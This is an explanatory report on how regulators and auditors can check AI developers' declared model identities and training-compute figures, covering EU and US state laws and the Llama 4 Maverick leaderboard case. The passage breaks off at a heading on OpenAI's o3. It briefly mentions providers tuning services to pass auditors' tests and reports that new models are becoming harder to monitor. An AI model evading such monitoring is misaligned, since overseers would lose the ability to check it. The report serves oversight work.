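# Declared model identities and training compute figures as evidence in AI filings and audits

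## What developers declare about a model, and how a declaration can fail

A declaration is a statement in which an AI developer tells a regulator, an auditor or the public which model it has, or how it made that model. A declaration required by law, such as a notification to an authority, is also a filing. The items that matter most in a declaration are the model's identity and the amount of computation used to train it. Regulators use both to decide which rules apply, and auditors use the identity to define what their findings cover. The developer supplies both items. It also holds the model's files and runs the machines involved, and can change the files or the machines after making the declaration.

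In a hypothetical filing, a company tells a regulator that it has released a language model called Heron-2, that an outside laboratory tested Heron-2 for dangerous capabilities and found none, and that training took 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

### The model and the service around it

A model consists of its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the program that runs them. Heron-2 has 70 billion weights, stored on disk as a set of large files. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, also define the model as its weights and source code and assign everything else to the "system", though they add that the field has no common distinction between model and system.

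Training changes a model's weights continually, so engineers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. The weights of Heron-2 on 3 March are one checkpoint and those on 24 March are another, and they may behave differently in a test. An alias is a model name that the developer can move from one checkpoint to another. Customers who ask for "heron-latest" may get a March checkpoint in April and a June checkpoint in July.

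People who use a commercial model usually send text to a served system, meaning everything that helps produce the answer, and rarely handle the model's weights themselves. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list the system's parts as the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider adds), document retrieval, filters against misuse, settings, serving software and hardware, which are combined only when a request is made. A student with a free account and a bank with a contract can both select Heron-2 and get the same weights with different filters.

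A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, tests and limits. Longer ones are often called system cards. The card for Heron-2 might give a score on a coding test, the date of the test and a warning against medical use. The card describes the model at one point in time and stays the same when the service changes.

### Counting the computation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 0.37 by 1.52. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which engineers measure in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of one NVIDIA A100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, which would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that speed, a company would need about 53,000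 of these chips running for a week to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the main threshold in European law. In practice it would need more, because chips do not stay at peak speed during training.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

Computer security has tools for tying statements to files and machines. One is the hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing the last digit of any one of Heron-2's 70 billion numbers changes the hash, so two people can check whether they have the same file by comparing hashes.

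A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a certain key vouched for a file or statement. If a developer signs the sentence "the Heron-2 released on 2 April has this hash", anyone can check who vouched for it, and the developer will find it hard to disown later. The signature does not show that the sentence is true, because a developer can validly sign a false one.

An attestation is a signed statement, usually produced by hardware, about which software or model a machine loaded. A server that answers as Heron-2 could return an attestation containing the hash of the weights it loaded, and an auditor could compare that hash with the laboratory's. The auditor still has to trust the hardware and whoever set it up. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the method does not protect against a provider who controls the entire attestation system.

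### What the two declarations decide

The declared identity specifies which system a test result or legal duty applies to. Ristea and Mavroudis split any safety claim into two assertions: that a certain configuration was tested and found to have some property, and that people who use the system under that name reach the same configuration. The second assertion can be false even if the laboratory's work was faultless. In that case, the finding on Heron-2 is true of some configuration, but nobody can tell which one. Ordinary software engineering solved most of this problem long ago. A public record of a security flaw lists the affected versions of a program, and an audit of a device's built-in software cites the software's hash. Neither makes the software safe, but a later reader can work out whether the finding applies to their copy. The name of a hosted AI model routes requests to a service,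 and a reader can't use it to work out whether a finding applies to the configuration they reach.

Asking the model what it is does not help much either. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026), a protocol for identifying models that companies offer under code names, cites community tests in which models revealed nothing under hostile questioning, and others in which locally run models wrongly identified themselves as Anthropic's Claude.

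The compute figure often determines whether a developer has a duty. Heim and Koessler recommend training compute as a first filter for models that deserve closer scrutiny because it tends to rise with what a model can do, takes little effort to calculate and is available before release, though they call it an imperfect proxy for risk. The EU's AI Act uses it in roughly this way. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has further duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

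Heron-2's declared training compute of 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP is just below that threshold. If the figure is right, it does not trigger the further duties, but if it is too low, they may well apply and the regulator would lack its usual reason to ask about them. The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, but somebody has to notice the model first.

### The four links

A regulator who relies on the Heron-2 declaration takes four things to be true:

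- The name points to one set of weights.
- Those weights are the ones that the laboratory tested.
- The tested weights are the ones that the service runs for its users.
- The stated training history is true.

A model name in a filing, such as "Heron-2", can refer to more than one set of weights. This happens when the developer moves an alias to new weights, but the name may have been ambiguous from the start. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, observes that developers keep several checkpoints, variants with different late-stage training, preview builds for partners, and versions for single customers. "Heron-2" could mean any of these.

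Timing is the easiest problem to imagine with the laboratory's test. The laboratory might receive the checkpoint of 3 March. The developer might then train for three more weeks, release the checkpoint of 24 March under the same name and print the laboratory's result in the model card. The result would describe a different checkpoint from the one released, even if nobody had lied. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list "ensuring the correct model is evaluated" among the main difficulties when states examine each other's models. They propose confirming that the code and weights under evaluation are the same as those in training or deployment.

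The system that users reach may differ from the one that was tested. In model substitution, a provider can save money by running a smaller related model under the declared name, or the same weights rounded to fewer digits. The risk can also change when the weights match. Brundage and colleagues describe configuration drift, in which the developer keeps the same checkpoint but relaxes a filter or switches on a new tool. An auditor who tested Heron-2 with its filters on therefore knows rather little about how it behaves without them.

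The training history differs from the rest because it concerns the past. Comparing files or configurations can, in principle, show whether two models are the same, but a file's hash contains no information about the training that produced it. The declared history is false if, for example, the developer omits a late stage of training from the compute total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing compute-based regime has an independent technical means of verifying a reported figure or whether developers have disclosed the relevant training runs.

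*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats undisclosed training runs separately from understated ones. A regulator has a figure to recalculate if a developer understates a run's compute, but has to find the run first if the developer never mentions it, for instance by keeping a database of large computing clusters or by protecting whistleblowers.

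### Four causes of a wrong declaration

A broken link makes a declaration wrong without revealing why, and the reason decides what a regulator ought to do about it.

Some wrong declarations are honest mistakes. A clerk copies the wrong hash into a form, or an engineer estimates the chip-hours in advance and the run goes on longer than planned. The Commission accepts a compute estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate within 30% of the reported figure. For Heron-2, 8.4 × 10²⁴ plus 30% is about 1.09 × 10²⁵, so an honest developer could report a figure below the threshold for a model that is above it.

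Developers can fix an error by recalculating the figure from their records and correcting the filing. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report two estimates of training compute, one based on the hardware and one on the size of the model, and that a gap of more than tenfold be treated as evidence of non-compliance. That test would catch only gross mistakes. A figure that is wrong by a factor of three would pass, though an error of that size could put a model on the wrong side of a nearby threshold.

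When a definition is ambiguous, two careful people can arrive at different compute figures without either having miscounted. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the large main training run, partly because the fine-tuning that follows usually used around 1% as much compute. Erben and colleagues have since described developers who add large amounts of compute to existing models after pre-training. The Commission asks developers, as a general rule, to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic data (training material produced by a model) and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. However, the developer need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, or to train a parent model whose outputs were used to train a smaller one. The Commission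 concedes that a precise and exhaustive list of what to count is not feasible.

The definition of "model" is also unsettled. Erben and colleagues point out that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified old one. The authority has to settle the definition, because the developer's logs can't. Until it does, the developer should state which counting rule it followed, so that others can work out what the figure would be under a different rule.

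A declaration can also be true when the developer makes it and false a month later. Ristea and Mavroudis regard this as normal for a hosted service, whose staff update its parts for maintenance, safety or capacity. Over two months in 2026, they repeatedly sent the same request to six OpenAI model names, collecting 69,600 observations, and recorded the code that OpenAI returned to identify the configuration behind each answer. Even under the steadiest name, a dated snapshot, the code took 37 different values, and the most frequent made up only 18.8% of the observations. A fixed name is therefore poor evidence of a fixed configuration, although the different codes do not prove that the weights changed, since the code also depends on hardware and serving software.

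Punishing a developer for routine changes of this sort would be inappropriate, unless the developer had a duty to report them and did not. It helps to put a date and version on every declaration, give prompt notice of changes that matter, and test again when a change is large. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

A declaration is deceitful when the developer knows it is false. A developer may lie to sell a cheap model at the price of an expensive one, or report a low compute figure to stay outside the rules. Asking for a correction achieves little, because the developer would supply the corrected records too. The auditor needs evidence that the developer cannot shape, such as records from a cloud company or accounts from staff who are free to talk, and deceit needs to carry legal penalties. Even then, auditors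 may still miss deceit. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider who can recognise an auditor's test questions can tune the service to pass them. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four assurance levels, and think the lower two can detect some errors but are less likely to detect fraud. The upper two address deliberate deception, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that neither was feasible yet.

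A legitimate change of configuration can alter a model's observable behaviour more than an undisclosed change to its weights. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-27B, a model with public weights, as a coding assistant in nine configurations that a provider might legitimately choose. Three of these moved its behaviour farther from the default (median distances of 4.6 to 13.5 on a standardised scale) than three altered versions of the weights did (1.7 to 3.1). When they compared the service with the default configuration alone, their test wrongly flagged honest providers in 68.6% of audits. When they compared it with all nine, the rate fell to 1.4%. An auditor therefore needs to know beforehand which configurations the declaration permits.

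### The order of the checks

The auditor first establishes what the law required the developer to declare and under which definitions. The next step is to establish which checkpoint and configuration the name and model card refer to, using hashes and signatures to identify them precisely. The auditor can then check whether the service runs that model, first by testing its answers from outside and then, if the developer cooperates, by using secure hardware and cryptographic proofs. The auditor checks the compute figure separately by calculating what it should be and comparing the declared number with other records. Finally, the auditor reviews any changes made since the declaration and decides how far to rely on it.

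## What AI laws require to be declared, and what a false declaration costs

An auditor reading the file on Heron-2 needs to know which of its statements the law required, because a false statement in a required filing can carry a very different penalty from one in a voluntary model card. Of the four laws described here, only the EU's AI Act requires developers to write down a compute figure. The California, New York and Illinois laws use training compute to determine whether a developer has any duties under them, but they do not list the figure among the things the developer must report.

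### The EU's AI Act

The Act's basic duties for general-purpose models apply to anyone who places one on the EU market. The European Commission's guidelines treat training compute above 10²³ FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, images or video. Additional duties apply to models with systemic risk. Heron-2 is just below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for that category, so its provider has only the basic duties.

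Under Article 52, a developer whose model crosses the upper threshold must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will. The two weeks can begin before training ends, because a company allocates the chips for a large run in advance and can estimate its total compute. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means a compute figure. The developer may also argue in the notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument.

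The notification goes only to the Commission, which the Act requires to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk. Article 52 does not specify how a developer should identify its model, so a notification could name "Heron-3" without a hash or a checkpoint date. A developer that calculates 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP sends no notification, so the Commission has no calculation to check.

Article 53 still requires developers in both layers to draw up technical documentation and keep it current. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the model's release date, architecture, number of parameters, training time, and the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of floating-point operations). For a model with systemic risk, the documentation must also describe, where applicable, how the software components around the model fit together, so it covers part of the served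 system. Heron-2's developer therefore has to record its 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but it does not have to hand over the document until the Commission's AI Office or a national authority asks for it.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, do not have to prepare this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. This exemption complicates compute checks because whether a developer must document its compute depends largely on how much it used, and a developer that believes it is below the threshold has no duty to record its calculation.

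The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, provides a form for meeting the documentation duty. A signatory enters the model's name, the public versions that the form covers, the training compute, and the method used to measure or estimate it. The form also has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, if available. A developer that distributes the model's files can enter a hash, and one that runs the model as a service can enter the service's web address. The address is much weaker evidence than a hash, because the developer can change the weights behind it at any time.

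### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 91 allows it to request the technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself, either because the documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

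An expert with access under Article 92 could compare the model that answers users with the one described in the documentation. Access to a finished model reveals much less about the compute used to train it, so the AI Office would depend on the training records that the developer hands over under Article 91. Neither article prescribes a method for testing a declared name or recalculating a compute figure, so the Office would have to find its own.

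Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine if the developer, intentionally or through negligence, breached the Act's duties, supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, or refused access for an evaluation. Stan notes that refusing an information request is itself grounds for a fine. The fault requirement gives some protection to a developer that makes an honest mistake despite taking reasonable care, but copying the wrong hash into a form may well count as negligence.

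The AI Office used Article 91 for the first time on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI models, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. In Mätzler's reading, the Office now expects developers to have checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. The Office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their further duties under Article 55.

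Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than thirty. It describes two sets of requests, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. The second was aimed especially at developers who had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published the required summary of their training data.

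It is hard to tell from these accounts how closely the Office examined anyone's compute figure. Developers need such a figure to check their models against the systemic-risk criteria, so the requests at least gave them a reason to calculate one. In its follow-up questions in November, the Commission instead asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

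Uuk's newsletter also summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as those about compute use and evaluation results. Their account of the Act seems accurate as of late 2026. The Commission can demand an answer, but it can punish a false one only if someone discovers that it is false. The AI Office has opened a tool for whistleblowers, another for complaints, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models, any of which might provide the first sign of a false declaration.

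### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", defined as those who have trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This is ten times the EU's upper threshold. Heron-2 would remain outside the law even if its true training compute were ten times the declared figure.

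The statute, reproduced in AGORA's public collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer must include any part of a run that used integer arithmetic. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. The statute does not give a method for calculating the total or a margin of error like the Commission's 30%.

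A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. The report has to give:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output it supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

The list does not include training compute, and the statute does not require it in the other filings either: the safety framework that large developers must publish, their regular summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services about risks from internal use, and the reports of safety incidents. The statute uses the 10²⁶ figure only to determine which developers it covers. A developer that concludes it has used 7 × 10²⁵ operations can treat itself as below the threshold without telling anyone, and a developer above the threshold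 need not say by how much.

The rules on identity require nearly as little. The list does not include the model's name, a version number, a checkpoint or a hash, though a report would presumably name the model. A developer can comply by putting the required items in a model card or system card. Reports of critical safety incidents must state the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. They do not have to identify the model, so an official who receives one may have to ask which model it concerns.

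Large frontier developers, whose annual revenue with affiliates exceeds $500 million, must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Of the law's requirements, these summaries come closest to connecting a test with a release. But they do not have to identify the checkpoint the evaluators received, so no required entry would show whether it differed from the released one.

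SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they follow their published framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

This ban would probably cover a false claim that an outside laboratory tested the released model, since the claim concerns the management of risk. It is less certain to cover a false compute figure, because a prosecutor would have to argue that the number of operations amounts to a statement about catastrophic risk. If a developer understated its compute to escape the law, the state could more easily argue that the developer failed to publish the required documents, but it would still have to show that the true figure was above 10²⁶ operations.

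SB 53 sets a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and it applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up with revenue of $200 million that trains a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report and may not lie about catastrophic risk, but it faces no civil penalty under SB 53 for lying. Other laws on fraud or consumer deception still apply, and may be the greater deterrent.

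California's officials have no power like the EU's to evaluate a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a policy paper from an advocacy group, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53's new whistleblower protections help, but they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This matters for compute figures because an engineer who schedules the chips, and so knows how long they ran, may not be covered and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

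By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that decide coverage. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer or model is covered, and aim for definitions that make this possible. A threshold based on total operations does poorly by that standard, because the developer holds most of the records needed to count them.

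### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the 2025 version with one that closely follows California's law. It has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same contents for the transparency report and the same ban on misleading statements. Like California, New York uses compute to decide coverage but does not list the compute figure among the items that developers must report.

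The main addition is a disclosure statement, which a large frontier developer must file with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands or the information changes materially. The statement has to identify the developer by its trading names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, but the statute does not list the company's models among the required details. The office will publish the names of developers that have filed, so a regulator elsewhere can see that a company regards itself as covered, but not which of its models brings it under the law.

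New York has two sets of penalties. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if it omits a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaches its own framework. The attorney general has to sue for these penalties. The new office can impose the other penalty, for false information in the disclosure statement, after notice and a hearing. That penalty is $1,000 for each day the developer fails to correct the information. A year without a correction would cost $365,000, less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue that makes a developer "large".

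New York's office can make rules to implement the Act, and this power could matter more than the fines. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It also decides the form of the disclosure statement and what further information belongs in it. The office might therefore be able to require a compute figure, the method behind it, or a hash for each released model without a new law. It is unclear whether it will, and a developer could challenge a rule that went too far beyond the statute.

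### Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same 10²⁶ threshold and the same list for transparency reports, but adds an annual outside audit. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though large developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish a safety framework and begin the audits. The paragraph on transparency reports contains no later date, so that duty appears to start in 2027. A law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), can be read as placing it in 2028, but a developer would be unwise to rely on the later date.

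Large developers must provide the summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This provision comes closer than any other in the three state laws to addressing how to check a declaration. A common format would help an auditor compare claims across many models or notice that a test result changed between two versions of a report. It does not connect the claims to a set of weights, because the statute does not require the summaries to contain an identifier that the auditor could test.

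The annual audit is more promising because the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The audit report must explain its method and the nature of the information reviewed. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. An auditor could use its access to ask which checkpoint the outside evaluators received and compare that checkpoint's hash with the hash of the released one.

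The Act does not require the auditor to do so, however. The audit covers compliance with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements, and the statute leaves the technical method to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. A developer that understates its compute as below 10²⁶ also never hires an auditor, so the audit cannot catch the understatement that would matter most.

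Illinois requires a disclosure statement much like New York's from 1 January 2027, with yearly renewal. The penalties are also up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but in Illinois they also cover failure to have the audit done. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for uncorrected false information in the disclosure statement.

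### The White House accord

There is no comparable federal statute. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though later reports name SpaceX instead of xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and concerns internal controls, audits and board oversight.

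It had no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) summarises the White House statement that gives these dates. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

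None of the dated commitments requires a company to specify a model version or state a compute figure, and the accord has no legal penalty for a false statement. Each auditor will have to settle in the contract which models and configurations the work covers and what records the company must produce. Otherwise, a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has no agreed way to check whether the model presented as Heron-2 is actually Heron-2.

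### The regimes compared

| Regime | Model identity | Compute figure | Recipient and timing | Maximum penalty | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Description in technical documentation; the voluntary Code's form adds versions and, where available, a hash or web address | Required in documentation, with an exemption for some open-source models; in practice also in the notification above 10²⁵ FLOP | Commission, within two weeks of meeting or expecting to meet the threshold; documentation on request; neither is public | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Information requests and model evaluations; no set method |
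| California SB 53 | Release date and description; no version or hash | Decides coverage above 10²⁶ operations; not a listed item in any filing | Public, at or before release | $1 million per violation, large developers only | No audit or evaluation power; whistleblower protections |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California; disclosure statement identifies the company | As in California; the new office may be able to require more | Public report at or before release; disclosure statement to the state every two years or after material changes | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for uncorrected false disclosure | No audit duty; the office can make rules |
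| Illinois Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in New York; risk summaries in machine-readable form | As in California | Public report at or before release; disclosure statement to the state every year or after material changes | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for uncorrected false disclosure in the engrossed bill | Annual outside audit of large developers from 2028; no set test of identity or compute |
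| White House accord | No dated commitment | No dated commitment | Companies hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | None | External auditor, with no date for finishing |

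## Establishing which model a name and a model card refer to

None of the laws described above requires a developer to state which checkpoint a model name refers to. An auditor who opens the Heron-2 file therefore has to find out which weights the name refers to, and what else the developer has included in the system, before checking any other claim about the model.

### What can differ under one name

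Most commercial models have at least two names, one for the public and one that programmers type into their requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives both, "GPT-5.4 Thinking" and "gpt-5.4-thinking". OpenAI also says there that no GPT-5.3 Thinking exists, so GPT-5.4 Thinking should be compared with GPT-5.2 Thinking. An auditor should therefore not assume that version numbers are consecutive. The name in a request may be an alias or a dated version. A dated version is better in a filing, but it does not keep the whole service constant, as Ristea and Mavroudis found with a dated OpenAI name.

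Checkpoints can differ in how they were trained as well as in date. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Some also make a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the refusals, so that testers can measure what the model can do. If Heron-2's developer made such a version on 24 March, "the checkpoint of 24 March" could mean either of two sets of weights that would respond very differently to a question about nerve agents.

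The developer can also store the same weights in different number formats. Heron-2 has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. At 8 bits each, they take up 70 gigabytes and the model needs fewer chips, but the rounding changes some of its answers. Engineers may well regard both versions as the same model, though their files and hashes differ.

A new system prompt can change a safety result while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Updates to the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, largely dealt with the problem. A business that reaches the model through the programming interface usually writes its own system prompt, so its users may not benefit from these updates.

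Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are also two names for one set of weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the general public with extra filters on topics such as cybersecurity and biology, and offers Mythos 5, with the relevant filters lifted, to a small number of vetted partners. When a filter on Fable 5 triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This routing affects test results. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the filters catch such requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. More than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, according to early Anthropic data cited in the Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. That average is of little use to an auditor studying cyberattacks, because the relevant sessions are probably concentrated among those that did involve a fallback.

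Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which determines how much work the model does before it answers. For its August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest setting, because the vast majority of use is at that setting, and its capability assessments at the highest, to get an upper bound. Both choices are sensible, but a reader who combines the two results will imagine a model that is as capable as the highest setting and as well-behaved as the lowest, which OpenAI did not test.

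The measured gap between two models can also depend on which tools the tester gives them. When Anthropic had its models play the card game Slay the Spire, a memory stored in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's.

### The identity record

An auditor can deal with these differences by asking for an identity record, which lists everything that determines the configuration behind a name. The developer should fill in one record for each configuration, so a name that covers both a tested version and a served version needs two records. The table shows the minimum a record should contain, with invented entries for Heron-2.

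| Field | What the developer states | Heron-2 as the laboratory tested it | Heron-2 as free users get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Public name, name used in requests, and whether the developer can move it | "heron-2-preview", fixed | "heron-latest", an alias |
| Checkpoint | Date, stage of training, variant and hash | 3 March, before the last three weeks of training | 24 March, final |
| Number format | Bits per weight | 16 | 8 |
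| System prompt | Full text, or its version and hash | None | Version 7 of the app's prompt |
| Filters | Name, version, sensitivity, and what happens when one triggers | Off | Biology and cybersecurity filters on |
| Reasoning effort and limits | Setting, length limit, time limit, attempts per question | High, no length limit, one attempt | Low, short answers |
| Tools and memory | Everything the model can call or store | Running code | Web search |
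| Routing | Other models that may answer, and when | None | Heron-1 answers requests that a filter catches |
| Scope and dates | Customers, regions, first and last day | The laboratory, 5 to 12 March | All free accounts from 2 April |
| Responsible party | Legal entity, person who vouches for the record, date | Research department, 4 March | Release manager, 2 April |

The two Heron-2 records differ in every field, although nobody in the example has done anything unusual. The laboratory tested with the filters off and the reasoning effort high, which usually overstates what a free user can get out of the model, so a finding of no dangerous capability would probably still hold for that user. But three more weeks of training could have added a capability, and the laboratory never tested the model with web search, so the auditor would want new tests to cover both changes.

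If a developer considers the text of a system prompt or the sensitivity of a filter confidential, the auditor can read it on the company's premises and keep only a hash. An outside researcher who tests Heron-2 through its public interface can't fill in the checkpoint or the number format, and should write "unknown" there instead of repeating the product name. The legal entity is easy to overlook. Anthropic states in its June card that Anthropic Ireland, Limited is the provider of its models in the European Economic Area, so a request from the EU's AI Office would presumably go to that company.

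### Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta also had a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The experimental model ranked near the top, but it differed from the one Meta had released.

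In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog on 8 April, LMArena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and promised to add the downloadable version. AI News reports that this version, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct, ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

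The German technology site Heise notes in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had entered the model under its correct name. But Meta did not state that the results did not apply to the version people could download. Readers could easily have taken "experimental" to mean an early copy of the same model. Only the checkpoint field of an identity record would have shown them that Meta had trained this version specially for conversation.

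LMArena could correct the ranking because the weights of the released model were public. With a closed model, it would have had to rely on the developer to say which version the API served.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta variants on the LMArena leaderboard in a single month before the Llama 4 release. LMArena did not require companies to publish every variant they tried, and nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard matched the one behind the company's public interface. Many of these researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

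Testing many variants and reporting the best one inflates the score even if the variants are equally good. If 27 identical variants each get a score with a random error of 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. An auditor should ask how many variants the developer tested as well as which one it reported. Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish all scores permanently and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

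LMArena's leaderboard policy gives priority to services that the model's creator hosts. Another company can list its own service if it discloses which models the service uses and keeps the service under version control. These rules make an entry easier to trace, but a regulator still needs the developer to identify the same version in its filing.

### OpenAI's o3 as previewed and as released

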